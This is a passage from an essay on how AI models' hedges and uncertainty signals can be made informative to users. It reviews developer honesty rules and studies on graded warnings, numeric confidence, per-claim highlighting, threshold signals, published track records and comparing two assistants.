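The two leading developers' written rules do not ask assistants to exaggerate their doubts or hide them. Anthropic's constitution, which criticises "excessive" caveats, also sets a standard of honesty, and Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "Calibrated" among its parts. An assistant that met this standard would express as much doubt as it had. Anthropic's reason, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, is that "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us".

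In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). That October, it introduced another revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganised the document around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

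The October revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. OpenAI's 2025 version was more specific about hedging than these summaries, tying expressions of uncertainty to whether they would change what the user does.

These rules describe something close to the careful assistant, but the seller can't tell from them whether she has one. A promise to hedge well is as easy to make as a hedge, and she probably hasn't read the promise. It becomes more useful if outsiders test it. A developer that says its model hedges when the doubt matters implies that hedged answers will be wrong noticeably more often than plain ones, and anyone with a set of questions and correct answers can check that.

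### Ways of keeping a hedge informative

A developer could also change the form of the warning, or give users evidence from outside the conversation. Each of the four views gives reasons to expect some of these methods to work and others to fail.

| Method | Reason to expect it to help | Reason to expect trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Several strengths of warning | Alarm research: the strongest stays rare and usually justified | Incentives: a developer that fears blame uses the strongest for everything |
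| Numbers instead of words | Learning: users can correct a steady scale | Face value: new users believe a miscalibrated figure |
| Doubt attached to a particular claim | Face value: users see where to look | Alarm research: more marks mean more false alarms |
| One signal at the point where the user should act | Face value: users can follow it without any translation | Learning: it hides detail that an experienced user could have used |
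| A published track record | Incentives: it is hard to fake if an outsider compiles it | Learning: an overall score doesn't teach what a hedge means |
| Comparing two assistants | Incentives: each has to compete to be believed | Face value: users choose whichever sounds surer |

Even if the assistant still warned the seller about 80 answers, warnings of different strengths would help her. If it marked the 30 shaky answers "please check this" and the 50 sound ones "probably right", she could look up only the first group, and her total would be 160 units, the same as with well-placed hedges.

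Engineers call such systems likelihood alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared one with an ordinary on-off alarm among people who were also working on a second task. People with the likelihood alarm trusted it more, complied with it more and did better on both tasks. When people could check alarms against the underlying data, those with the on-off alarm made fewer mistakes about the alarms but fell behind on the second task, while those with the likelihood alarm did not.

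A language model would need a few fixed hedging phrases that kept the same order of strength across subjects, which current models' hedges often don't. The developer would also have to avoid attaching the strongest phrase to every answer, because that would again give users the same message every time, and a more alarming one.

Numbers let people with different stakes use the same warning. If the assistant states a 25% chance of error, one seller can accept the answer while another, with more expensive stock, checks it. Numbers also helped the road managers in LeClerc's study. But their usefulness depends on how well the model can vary them from answer to answer, and some current models report more than 90% confidence in nearly every answer.

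### One signal at the point of decision

More detail can also make decisions worse. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or refuse applications based on real loans, paying them 10 cents for each correct decision. Some had no AI, some saw an AI's risk score, and the rest saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on their group.

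The 50% threshold was the point at which someone relying on the AI alone should switch from refusing to approving. People who saw this signal decided about 7% faster than those who saw the full score and were 4 percentage points more accurate. They were also 6 points more accurate than people with no AI. The other two thresholds did not work as well.

The signal contained less information than the score, but people used it better. If the AI gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, an officer who gives the AI too little weight and has a bad feeling about the application will refuse. If she sees only "above 50%", she can't distinguish this applicant from one at 95%, so she finds the signal more persuasive than a 60% score and is more likely to approve. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe this as pooling cases people get wrong with cases they would have got right.

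Many of the specialists also liked the simpler signal. When they could choose, over half preferred either a yes-or-no signal or no AI to the full score. Those who chose the yes-or-no signal would give up more than a third of their bonus for it. Setting a different threshold for each person might help further. The researchers predicted that moving about 45% of the specialists to a better-suited threshold would add another 2.5 points of accuracy.

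For the seller, the equivalent is a hedge that appears whenever the chance of error is above 30%. But the assistant would have to know her costs to set that threshold, because the second seller needs it at 20% and a nurse asking about a dose might need it at 1%. The first seller could tell the assistant what a mistake would cost her, but otherwise a general-purpose assistant has to guess.

Two conditions made the result more favourable than it might be elsewhere. First, the specialists' own reading of an application added nothing to the AI's score, so they had no useful knowledge of their own to combine with the detail that was hidden from them. A user who does know something, like the fact-checkers whose web searches helped when the AI was near 50%, may need the number. Second, the theory assumes that the designer shares the user's goals and has publicly committed to a rule for sending the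 signal. An honest assistant doesn't yet have that credibility with a distrustful user, who may still read the signal as the same old caveat even if the assistant sets the right threshold for sending it.

### Doubt attached to a particular claim

When a seller asks an assistant how to post a loudspeaker, the answer may contain ten statements, only one of which is doubtful. If the assistant hedges that statement, she knows what to look up and can check it faster. She should also find it easier to tell the hedge from a habit, since a careless assistant is more likely to add a general caution at the end.

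Two studies from 2026 tested displays of this kind, with mixed results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step. The fourth saw doubtful words highlighted in red, with darker shades where the model was less certain.

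Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more. Scores for the whole answer or for each step did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the step-by-step scores also searched the web and followed links less often. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

One possible reason for the first result is that marking some words makes the rest look approved, much as users of the browser extension trusted replies without a flag. The shading was also based on the probability the model gave each word, which can be low because several phrasings would work. The researchers didn't select answers with good uncertainty scores, because they wanted to see how people respond to what models currently provide. So people were relying on an unreliable display instead of outside sources.

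In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further than marking the text. They first asked 12 daily users of language models to read long answers, highlight whatever seemed doubtful and explain their thinking as they went. These users found it hard to decide how much of a passage a doubt applied to, and became suspicious of very specific details. The researchers then built a system that groups doubtful material into things to check, ranks them by priority, explains each concern and suggests what to do about it.

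Eighteen people checked long answers under a limited budget, using both this system and a version with plain confidence cues. With the new system they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. The sample is small, and the participants had come to the experiment to check answers, which the seller no longer does. But the study suggests that a hedge is more useful if it gives the reader a next step. For example, "Look up the current watt-hour limit for batteries packed inside equipment" gives the seller a task she can finish in a minute.

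### A track record, or a second assistant

The seller wouldn't have to count errors herself if an assistant's published record gave separate error rates for hedged and plain answers, such as "50% of hedged answers and 10% of plain answers were wrong". She could then heed a careful assistant's hedges from the first day, before seeing any outcomes, and ignore hedges from an assistant whose two error rates were similar.

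The labels in Erlei and colleagues' market suggest that people can use even an incomplete record to avoid bad systems, but the researchers guaranteed those labels. Companies tend to publish only favourable results, so an outside tester would have to choose the questions and repeat the test for each new version. The rates would also depend on the subject, and a good record on general knowledge might not hold for customs forms. Users might also draw too broad a conclusion from a poor record, like the people who were told that an AI's confidence was unreliable and then trusted its answers less as well.

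Feedback on her own questions would avoid the problem of subject matter, but it takes time and somebody has to supply the right answers.

The seller could also put the same question to two assistants. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) works out when such a comparison rewards honesty. In the basic model, one speaker knows the answer and the other knows nothing, and each wants the judge to pick it as the expert. The judge has only a rough estimate of the truth, but she knows how far off it could be, so she can reject any answer outside that range.

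In the best equilibrium for the judge, the informed speaker tells the truth, and the uninformed speaker gives answers that are distributed like true ones, hoping they fall within the range she finds plausible. If only one speaker's answer is plausible, she knows that speaker is the expert. If her rough idea of the answer can be off by at most a tenth of the full range of possible answers in either direction, the model's rules imply that she rejects the uninformed speaker outright about 81% of the time and chooses correctly 91% of the time, counting lucky guesses. If it can be off by up to half the full range, those figures fall to 33% and 67%.

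If she chose at random when both answers were plausible, the uninformed speaker would do best by giving moderate answers, which are more likely to seem plausible to her, and telling the truth might no longer be the informed speaker's best strategy. She can prevent this by favouring the more extreme answer. Doing so doesn't make her less likely to pick the expert, because when both answers are plausible, both speakers are equally likely to be the expert.

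This is the most optimistic result for an honest speaker, because truth-telling is the best strategy even when the judge only chooses between two answers. A speaker with no rival, like the one in Morris's model, lacks this protection. But the model covers answers without hedges, and the authors present it as a theory with testable predictions. Real users also don't follow its tie-breaking rule, and even experienced players in the quiz tournament gained little from comparing two agents' confidence scores. Two assistants may also make the same mistake if they learned from the same outdated web page.

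The comparison also works best for a user who already knows something about the subject. The seller knows domestic postage, so she would quickly spot which assistant was making things up about it. She can't rule out either answer about lithium batteries, so a second assistant just gives her another opinion to read. She would do better to spend the 3 units on looking up the carrier's rules.
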